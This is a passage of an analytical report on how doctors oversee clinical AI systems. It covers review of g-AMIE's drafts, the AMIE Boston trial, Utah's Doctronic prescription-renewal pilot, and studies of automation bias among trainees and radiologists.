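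A split of 13 to 4 would turn up about one time in 20 if the edits had no real effect and the ratings moved up or down at random. Even that overstates the evidence that the overseers' edits did harm, because g-AMIE's diagnoses began with high ratings and so had more room to fall than to rise. Vedadi and colleagues suggest this effect, regression towards the mean, as an explanation. The study therefore gives little reason to think that doctors make good drafts worse, but it also doesn't show that their review improves them.

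Raters judged the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3% they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. Some of this disagreement may come from the artificial setting. Nobody had told the overseers whether the patient was in an emergency department or a family doctor's clinic, and they may have imagined a different setting from the raters. Interviews with seven overseers also showed that they edited for several audiences at once, including the patient, the next clinician and whoever would handle the bill, and a rater looking only for the best diagnosis would give no credit for some of those edits.

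The overseers were better at catching invented or misremembered facts. The researchers found such errors in 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes, 14.3% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% of those by primary care doctors. In one case g-AMIE left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected errors of this kind. The transcript was beside the note, so an overseer who read both could see the contradiction.

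A wrong conclusion from correct facts is harder to spot. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 of the 60 cases by the automated rating, but the human raters thought that edits had improved the diagnosis in only 4. The two measures are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that overseers left most of the wrong leading diagnoses in place. g-AMIE's list included the correct diagnosis in 6 of the 11 cases.

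Questions that g-AMIE never asked are even harder for overseers to deal with, because the transcript doesn't contain the answers. On average, g-AMIE did not cover about a third of the red flags. Many of these omissions were probably harmless, since good clinicians don't ask about every red flag either. But if one mattered, overseers could get the answer only by asking for a follow-up consultation, which they did in one case in 15.

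The order of work may affect what a reviewer notices. The overseers saw g-AMIE's diagnosis before forming their own, which invites automation bias. In a much smaller study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors revised their own plans after seeing an AI's recommendations. Their adherence to guidelines rose to 70.0%, mostly because they added tests, treatments and referrals the AI had suggested, and they made very few harmful changes. One doctor rejected advice to start a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed that the patient needed it. A study of nine doctors is too small to show which order is better. Google could test this by asking some overseers for a diagnosis based only on the transcript before showing them the draft.

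### How much of the doctor's time it saves

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that primary care doctors spent on a full typed consultation in an earlier AMIE study. This figure compares doctors in two different experiments. The time saved over an ordinary appointment could be smaller, because typing may be slower than talking.

Follow-up consultations reduce the time saved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 12. In a four-hour session, a doctor could do 12 consultations or 20 reviews. If one review in 15 leads to a 20-minute consultation, the average rises to 13.3 minutes per patient and the doctor can handle 18 patients, still 50% more than if she did every consultation herself.

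The time saving disappears if the doctor feels obliged to check everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed AI-written drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own writing and found no errors that put safety at risk. Their reviews still took as long as before, because they could not delegate responsibility for the contents and so checked them all. A clinic that plans its staffing around quick reviews gives its overseers a reason to skim.

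The g-AMIE overseers who gave interviews also found editing mentally demanding. They wanted bullet points instead of long paragraphs. They also wanted more choices than signing or asking for a follow-up, such as a button to ring the patient and ways to order tests or call an ambulance.

### How fair the comparison was

Doctors learn to link each question to a possible diagnosis and to tell the patient what they think as they go. In this study, they had to interview a stranger by text without telling the patient their conclusions, and they had no training in doing so. Language models are good at following unusual written instructions consistently. g-AMIE kept to the restriction better than primary care doctors did, but the rule was designed for software, and Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the result as a measure of how clinicians behave in practice.

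The same caution applies to the ranking of the human groups. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants beat the primary care doctors on most measures, but they had more experience on average, and nursing courses put more weight on letting patients tell their own story. A hospital should not use this study to decide which profession may work with less supervision.

Actors also make the interview easier for software. An actor has a script, one main problem and a diagnosis set in advance, whereas real patients may be vague, frightened or wrong about their medicines. A doctor in the room can also see that someone is pale or examine a tender abdomen, but the study restricted the human groups to text, so they could do neither.

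The overseers did not know who had written each note, but g-AMIE's notes were so much longer that some overseers may have guessed which were its. A fuller note can also look more thorough than the interview behind it. Vedadi and colleagues found no significant link between length and ratings, though they could not rule out that length affected how complete the notes seemed or how much the overseers edited. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

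Stutz and Harris say the results should not be read as showing that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians. A clinic deciding whether to adopt this workflow would instead need to compare g-AMIE and an overseer with an ordinary appointment, in which a doctor or nurse practitioner is free to examine the patient and give advice.

### Countersigning people and countersigning software

Vedadi and colleagues modelled g-AMIE on the way doctors already oversee nurse practitioners and junior doctors. They note that some clinics and hospitals require a doctor to co-sign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that these clinicians propose. Others use a written agreement that sets out what a nurse practitioner may do and sometimes requires a doctor to check their prescriptions or charts. Vedadi and colleagues consider g-AMIE closest to these agreements, but it works under a stricter rule, because a nurse practitioner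 with an agreement may diagnose and treat within its limits, whereas g-AMIE may not tell patients anything specific to their case until a doctor has signed.

"Countersignature" is also a slightly misleading word for what the overseer does, because nobody has signed before her. When a doctor approves a licensed nurse practitioner's plan, the nurse has already met the patient, reached a judgement and accepted some responsibility for it, and the doctor can ring her to ask how ill the patient looked. With g-AMIE, the overseer is the first qualified person to consider the case. A quick glance may be tolerable as a second check on an experienced colleague, but here it would be the only human judgement the patient gets.

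Supervising junior doctors also teaches them. A trainee whose senior corrects her plan should need less correction next year, and the senior can gradually allow her more independence. A hospital could relax its checks on software too, but only after measuring how often the software is wrong. This requires keeping both the AI's draft and the signed version, as the researchers did. If the audit log holds only the signed note, nobody can tell later whether the doctor missed a mistake by the software or introduced it herself.

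The person who signs does not always have to be a doctor. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, sends questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus reply. K Health, an American virtual clinic, uses a chatbot to interview patients and suggest diagnoses and treatments, but issues no prescription without a physician's explicit review. Utah's experiment with AI prescription renewals loosens that safeguard. The g-AMIE overseers were all experienced doctors, so the study cannot show how well a trainee, who may rely more on the draft, would do the same job.

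### Real patients in Boston

AMIE has since interviewed real patients under different rules. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent but not emergency problems chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the peer-reviewed version on 8 October 2026.

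In this trial AMIE did tell patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss at the appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live, could stop it if it seemed likely to cause harm, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. No doctor had to stop a conversation. The preprint reports that the supervising doctor stepped in with a remark three times, once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as a future one. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the Lancet version counts one hallucination, and clinical clarifications in five conversations.

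One clinician judged the AI interview somewhat harmful. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the possible diagnoses had included lymphoma, a cancer, and the clinician feared that this had made the patient anxious. Under g-AMIE's rule, a doctor would have seen this diagnosis first and could have removed it. However, the Boston patients left the chat with some idea of what might be wrong, which g-AMIE's patients would have had to wait for.

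Three doctors established the final diagnosis from the records eight weeks later. It was on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment, and was AMIE's first choice for 55. Other doctors, who did not know which plans were AMIE's, rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans about equally safe and appropriate but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient, reading the medical record and, in many cases, reading AMIE's transcript.

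Clinicians returned questionnaires for 60 visits and said that in 16 of them they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary beforehand. For the other 44, Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that the material helped them prepare in 33 and might have changed their approach in 25. Requiring a signature would prevent one version of this problem, because a g-AMIE patient receives no diagnosis until a doctor has at least opened the case.

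Nurse practitioners at the Boston practice work without direct oversight, but residents must settle the final plan with an attending. Residents were due to see 26 of the trial's 100 patients. For those visits, the researchers sent AMIE's transcript to the resident but not the attending, because residents could not predict which attending would supervise them. An attending could therefore have approved a plan that the AI had influenced without seeing the AI's output, unless the resident mentioned it.

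The Boston trial did not test delayed sign-off, because a doctor watched each chat, each patient had a separate appointment afterwards, and AMIE's treatment plans went only to the researchers. A larger study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, may come closer to testing it. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced this randomised comparison of AI and standard practice in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Their announcement does not specify whether a doctor will have to sign the AI's advice before patients receive it. Google said in June 2026 that the study had begun, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

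## Prescribing: a trial of blocked orders and Utah's AI renewals

The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's drafts could reject any of them. In 2006, two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia began testing a system that took this power away from prescribers. It blocked orders for a risky pair of drugs, and a prescriber who wanted to go ahead had to call the pharmacy. Twenty years later, Utah is testing almost the reverse, with an AI system that renews some prescriptions and a plan to phase out the doctor's prior review.

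### A block on warfarin and one antibiotic

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are more likely to bleed. Ordering software can warn prescribers about the combination, but they can usually dismiss the warning with a click. A hard stop is an alert that blocks an action and that the user cannot dismiss alone. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested something close to this in a randomised trial published in *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, a doctor who prescribed the two drugs together could not continue without calling the pharmacy. The software used a fixed rule, not AI, but the trial is a rare direct test of removing a prescriber's power to override.

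The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or to standard practice. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and that 342 of these generated an alert. The researchers counted a "desired response" when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the standard-practice group. Clinicians in the group with the block reordered the drug within ten minutes after the other 83 alerts.

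After six months, the university's review board, which protects people in research, stopped the trial. Four patients in the blocked group had waited for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine says the delays harmed none of them. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying the block "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people". He may have counted the delay itself as a harm.

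The ten-minute measure shows whether clinicians obeyed the alert, not whether they were right to obey it. The trial recorded a desired response even if a doctor gave up on an antibiotic that her patient urgently needed, so it probably counted the four delayed treatments as desired responses.

Clinicians whose orders were blocked dropped 111 orders after 194 alerts. At the other group's rate, they would have dropped about 26, so the block stopped roughly 85 more, or 21 for each of the four patients whose treatment it delayed. If a delay is as harmful as a serious bleed, the block does more good than harm only if the drug pair would have caused a serious bleed in more than about 1 in 21 of those 85 cases. If a bleed is twice as harmful as a delay, the threshold is 1 in 42. The trial was too small to measure how many bleeds the block prevented, and the number of delays could easily have been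 one or ten by chance.

### Alerts that prescribers can dismiss

Most drug alerts leave the decision with the prescriber. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, nearly all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. The reviewers singled out two exceptions, Strom's trial and a study of an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after the hospital introduced the antibiotic alert. In both cases, the software discouraged a treatment that is often unnecessary or risky but that some patients needed.

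Alerts that are easy to dismiss have the opposite weakness. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (AHRQ PSNet, 2016), a US government safety agency's summary of Strom's trial, notes that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those they think are clinically unimportant. At one academic emergency department, physicians overrode 64% of medication alerts. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn that when alerts are too numerous, doctors override important ones too. They studied a compromise at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where a doctor could override an interaction alert by entering a password, which takes more effort than a click but doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

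Whether to make an alert block the order depends on how many overrides are mistakes, which somebody has to judge by reading the patients' charts. Suppose doctors override 64 of 100 alerts, and reviewers consider 54 of those overrides reasonable and 10 mistaken. Blocking all 64 orders would mean 54 unnecessary calls to the pharmacy to catch at most 10 mistakes. If 8 of those mistakes were among just 12 overrides for one drug pair, blocking only that pair could catch most of the mistakes with 4 unnecessary calls.

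### How an AI renewal works in Utah

Utah announced its pilot with Doctronic, a New York company, on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend specific rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Its director, Zach Boyd, acknowledges in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that doctors see the lines between medical roles as "kind of sacred", but describes his department as "the entity that draws and redraws those lines all the time".

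The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and medicines for diabetes and high blood pressure. It excludes controlled drugs and injections. The list omits both drugs in Strom's trial but includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer drugs that prevent clots and can cause bleeding.

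The patient first proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed medicines. It then asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements to check for interactions. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal. The fee is $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

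The software must send a doctor any case that falls outside clinical guidelines, looks complicated or unsafe, or contains conflicting information, such as a more recent prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and may refer it to a doctor if they have concerns. These referrals go to Doctronic's own doctors, and the agreement does not require the company to consult the doctor who first prescribed the drug.

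Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, the software will be able to finalise those it classifies as routine, much as a technologist can finalise a normal smear, and will refer the rest to a doctor.

### When the doctor stops checking first

The agreement relaxes doctors' review of renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

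Press accounts give different numbers. Becker's reports that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement lists nine drug classes, so if Becker's is right, doctors might review 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case in that phase. The two parties may have changed the terms since signing, or the reports may be wrong.

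Reaching 250 patients does not automatically end the first phase. The Utah Department of Commerce told the state's medical licensing board in an April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, that the AI must first demonstrate consistent safety. The agreement lists several measures, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for any of them.

In the later phases, a prescription could carry the name of a clinician who has never looked at it. The agreement protects this "named prescriber" from professional discipline for lending her name to the renewal, provided she does not deal directly with the patient or another clinician. It also requires the AI label, presumably in part because a pharmacist who sees a doctor's name on a prescription would normally assume that the doctor had made a decision about the patient.

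As of October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every AI renewal before it reached the pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) had reported that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

### The first five months

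In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

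For every 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals, of which doctors would accept about 655 and question 65. It would refer the other 280 cases, of which about 193 would need a doctor's attention and 87 would not.

Fierce Healthcare adds that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure is biased in the AI's favour because nobody reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctor had accepted, so a second opinion could only add approvals. If second doctors had also reviewed those 655 and questioned 9% of them, another 59 would have been in dispute. Both doctors would then have accepted only about 596 of the 720 renewals, or 83%.

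The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the software didn't ask about a symptom, the doctor could not easily discover it, as with the questions g-AMIE never asked. Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small. The state has begun an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside firm that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the state considered them unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients,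 because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### What 250 reviews without a serious error can show

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. If each renewal has a chance *p* of containing a serious error, and errors occur independently, the chance of finding none in 250 is (1 − *p*)^250. This is about 5% when *p* is 1.2%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%. When a review finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this bound (3/250 = 1.2%).

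An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The real rate may be far lower, but 250 reviews are too few to show that. If doctors also found no serious error in the next 1,000 reviews, the upper bound would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they would have to review 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error.

The bound also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error, but doctors who see the AI's recommendation first may miss some through automation bias. If they notice only half, finding none in 250 renewals is compatible with a true rate of about 2.4%. The agreement also counts patients rather than renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that many patients return for a second or third drug, so the doctors may review more than 250 renewals. However, they learn less from several renewals for one patient than from the same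 number for different people.

A low overall error rate may hide a dangerously high rate for one drug. If each of the 250 patients renews one prescription, the 192 drugs average 1.3 patients each, and doctors may review renewals of some drugs only once or not at all. Suppose three of the patients take flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm, and all three renewals are correct. The 95% upper bound on the error rate for flecainide is still 63%. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class, as Becker's describes, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

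The software may also change after the reviews. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that it knows which referrals were too cautious. But software that approves more of those 87 cases will probably also approve some of the 193 that it was right to refer, so the earlier reviews would be weak evidence of the new version's safety. The state seems less eager to increase approvals. TechTarget reports that the state, in its data sheet, welcomed overcaution in a new system.

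Monthly sampling would be a weak safeguard for individual patients. If the AI issued 10,000 renewals in a month and 10 contained a serious error, a 5% sample would have a 60% chance of missing all 10, and a 10% sample a 35% chance. Unlike the recheck of normal smears, the sampling happens after the renewal has taken effect, so a patient could have been taking the wrong medicine for weeks before a doctor reviewed her case.

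### What medical bodies object to

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued in their letter that a renewal requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. Associated Press also reports that the five-member board overseeing the pilot consists of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

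The Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their safeguards. It also reminded the licensing board that the board's role is advisory, and invited it to examine the pilot's data. Boyd later told Fierce Healthcare that his office had set up a working group with the board.

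The state's answer deals with the first phase, but the main concern was about software that authorises renewals on its own. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, pressed this point in a June letter to the board. It argued that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not prove that the tool is safe to use alone. The college wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence about missed problems, medication errors and wrongly refused renewals, including whether these affect some groups of patients more than others. It also pointed out that a renewal request may be a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who might mention a headache or a rash when asking for a renewal. A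 clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

Oskowitz replies that the AI makes more checks than a doctor does in a typical visit. In an interview cited by Becker's, he called it "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but no published result supports that claim. Doctronic's proposal relied on the company's own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2%. The study did not test renewals, and the AI and the clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in only 81% of cases.

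The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals may not be very thorough either. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that a doctor covering for colleagues may approve a queue of requests with little review of recent tests. Pharmacists in Utah are already allowed to dispense an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's records. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a patient whom the AI turns away may run out of medicine. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

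These are reasons to compare the AI with a hurried doctor rather than an ideal one, but nobody has made that comparison. The memorandum acknowledges that national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem of missed medicines comes from difficulty getting a prescription. That figure includes patients who cannot afford their drugs, and an easier renewal would not help them.

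Surescripts shows the AI which medicines a patient has received, but not her blood pressure, kidney function or recent hospital stays. The office acknowledges in its memorandum that this missing information matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or speak to a doctor, without requiring either, partly on the grounds that the list already left out the drugs for which full records matter most. Yet in the same document it proposed that patients taking apixaban or rivaroxaban should have current laboratory results on file, which suggests that the list had not left out all of those drugs.

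### Who answers for a harmful renewal

Utah has promised not to take action under its licensing laws if Doctronic follows the agreement, but patients keep their right to sue. Under the agreement, the company is fully responsible for monitoring its system and must cover claims against the two state agencies involved. Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. A named prescriber who never looked at the renewal would be safe from state discipline, but the agreement does not protect her from a lawsuit.

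Doctronic's terms of service were much less generous to patients. In its memorandum, the state noted one clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another limiting each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would stay at $200 unless a patient renewed more than 50 prescriptions in six months. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which doctors can be sued.

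TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Liability is clearest in the first phase, because a doctor has approved the renewal and a court can ask whether that decision was reasonable. Once the AI acts alone, no individual will have made the decision, so a patient would have to show that the software or the company's supervision of it was at fault. The contract requires Doctronic to log every decision point, so the evidence should exist.

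### Revised terms and newer pilots

The memorandum of 6 May 2026 also proposed that Doctronic remove flecainide and similar drugs from its list. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, symptoms of a stroke, interacting painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients taking these three drugs would also see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year. Patients taking chlorthalidone, which removes salt and water from the body, would need a recent blood test.

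HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from the list, but does not name them. It is unclear whether the state adopted the other proposals. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October 2026, and the law allows one extension of up to a year. No extension seems to have been publicly announced.

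Utah has approved more pilots. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe eight acne creams and gels, which goes beyond renewal because the patient may never have used the drug. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another company, August AI, whose software will renew prescriptions under an arrangement similar to Doctronic's. The software will also screen patients for suicidal thoughts. HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

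| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Upper bound if the first stage has no serious error | 1.2% | 3% |

Nolla's first stage provides less evidence than Doctronic's, but a mistake with an acne cream will usually do less harm than one with a blood thinner. Nolla also met with the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This addresses one weakness of the Doctronic pilot, in which the company's own doctors check its software.

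The federal government has so far left these experiments to Utah. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts told Associated Press that this includes Doctronic's system. The company regards the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

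A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber. It does not appear to have become law, and in July 2026 the Associated Press still described prescribing as limited to licensed professionals under state and federal law. California's AB 1979, by contrast, bars AI from performing licensed functions.

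## Trainees: how less experienced readers respond to wrong AI advice

In Utah's pilot, doctors check renewals that an AI has already recommended, so the results depend on how well they notice a wrong recommendation. Researchers have measured this ability, mostly in radiology, by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice, and several have compared trainees with more senior colleagues. Less experienced readers usually follow wrong advice more often. This is a good reason for a senior doctor to check trainees' decisions about AI outputs, but a weaker reason to stop trainees from making them.

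### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale where 1 and 2 mean normal or benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

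*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 11 readers were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced, and five were very experienced, averaging more than 15 years in the job.

When the AI's suggestion was right, all three groups graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, inexperienced readers averaged 19.8% correct, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

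The radiologists received an AI suggestion with every reading, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes they would have made unaided. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that no patient's care depended on the answers and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

Seniority matters less when the AI is wrong less often. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, an inexperienced reader would grade about 62% of all mammograms correctly and a very experienced one about 71%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and readers responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, the figures would be about 77% and 80%. However, readers who have seen a system be right for months may check it less carefully than those who have seen ten correct suggestions.

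### Residents and cancers that the AI rated as low risk

Experience made a bigger difference in a study by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (October 2026). They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with a written description of the findings instead of images, and an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each resident saw correct estimates for some cases and wrong ones for the others. The residents then chose between a biopsy, more imaging, a short-term follow-up scan and routine screening.

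Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a rotation in breast radiology. The table shows their choices alongside the mammogram grades from 2023.

| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
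| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases: residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases: residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong AI estimates lowered the early residents' accuracy most in cancer cases, where a mistake would be most dangerous. These residents chose correctly in 92% of cancer cases when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong. The advanced residents did slightly better when the estimate was wrong (96%) than when it was right (88%), but this difference may be due to chance.

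A more plausible error might have fooled both groups, so this result does not show that four years of training fully protects a doctor from wrong AI advice. The wrong estimates were usually off by about 40 percentage points, and a trained reader could see that they conflicted with the written findings. The advanced residents evidently saw this, because their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 to 1. The early residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

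The advanced residents also had both more years of training and the breast rotation, and the study cannot separate their effects. A hospital that sets permissions by year might therefore be using the wrong measure. A third-year resident who has just finished the rotation may be safer with these outputs than a fourth-year resident who has not done it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the unaided readings that the mammogram experiment lacked. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless features instead of aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers called the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

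### Experienced and AI-trained doctors

The aneurysm study tested false marks, but even readers who work in screening every day can miss cancers that the AI fails to mark. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary clinics.

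Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI outputs critically. They worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half the doctors received the suggestions unaltered, and the others received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

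The doctors with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases. Those with faulty suggestions scored 73.3%, and their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so making the advice optional did not protect them. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Qazi and colleagues designed the trial to measure the harm from wrong advice in general, not to compare juniors with seniors.

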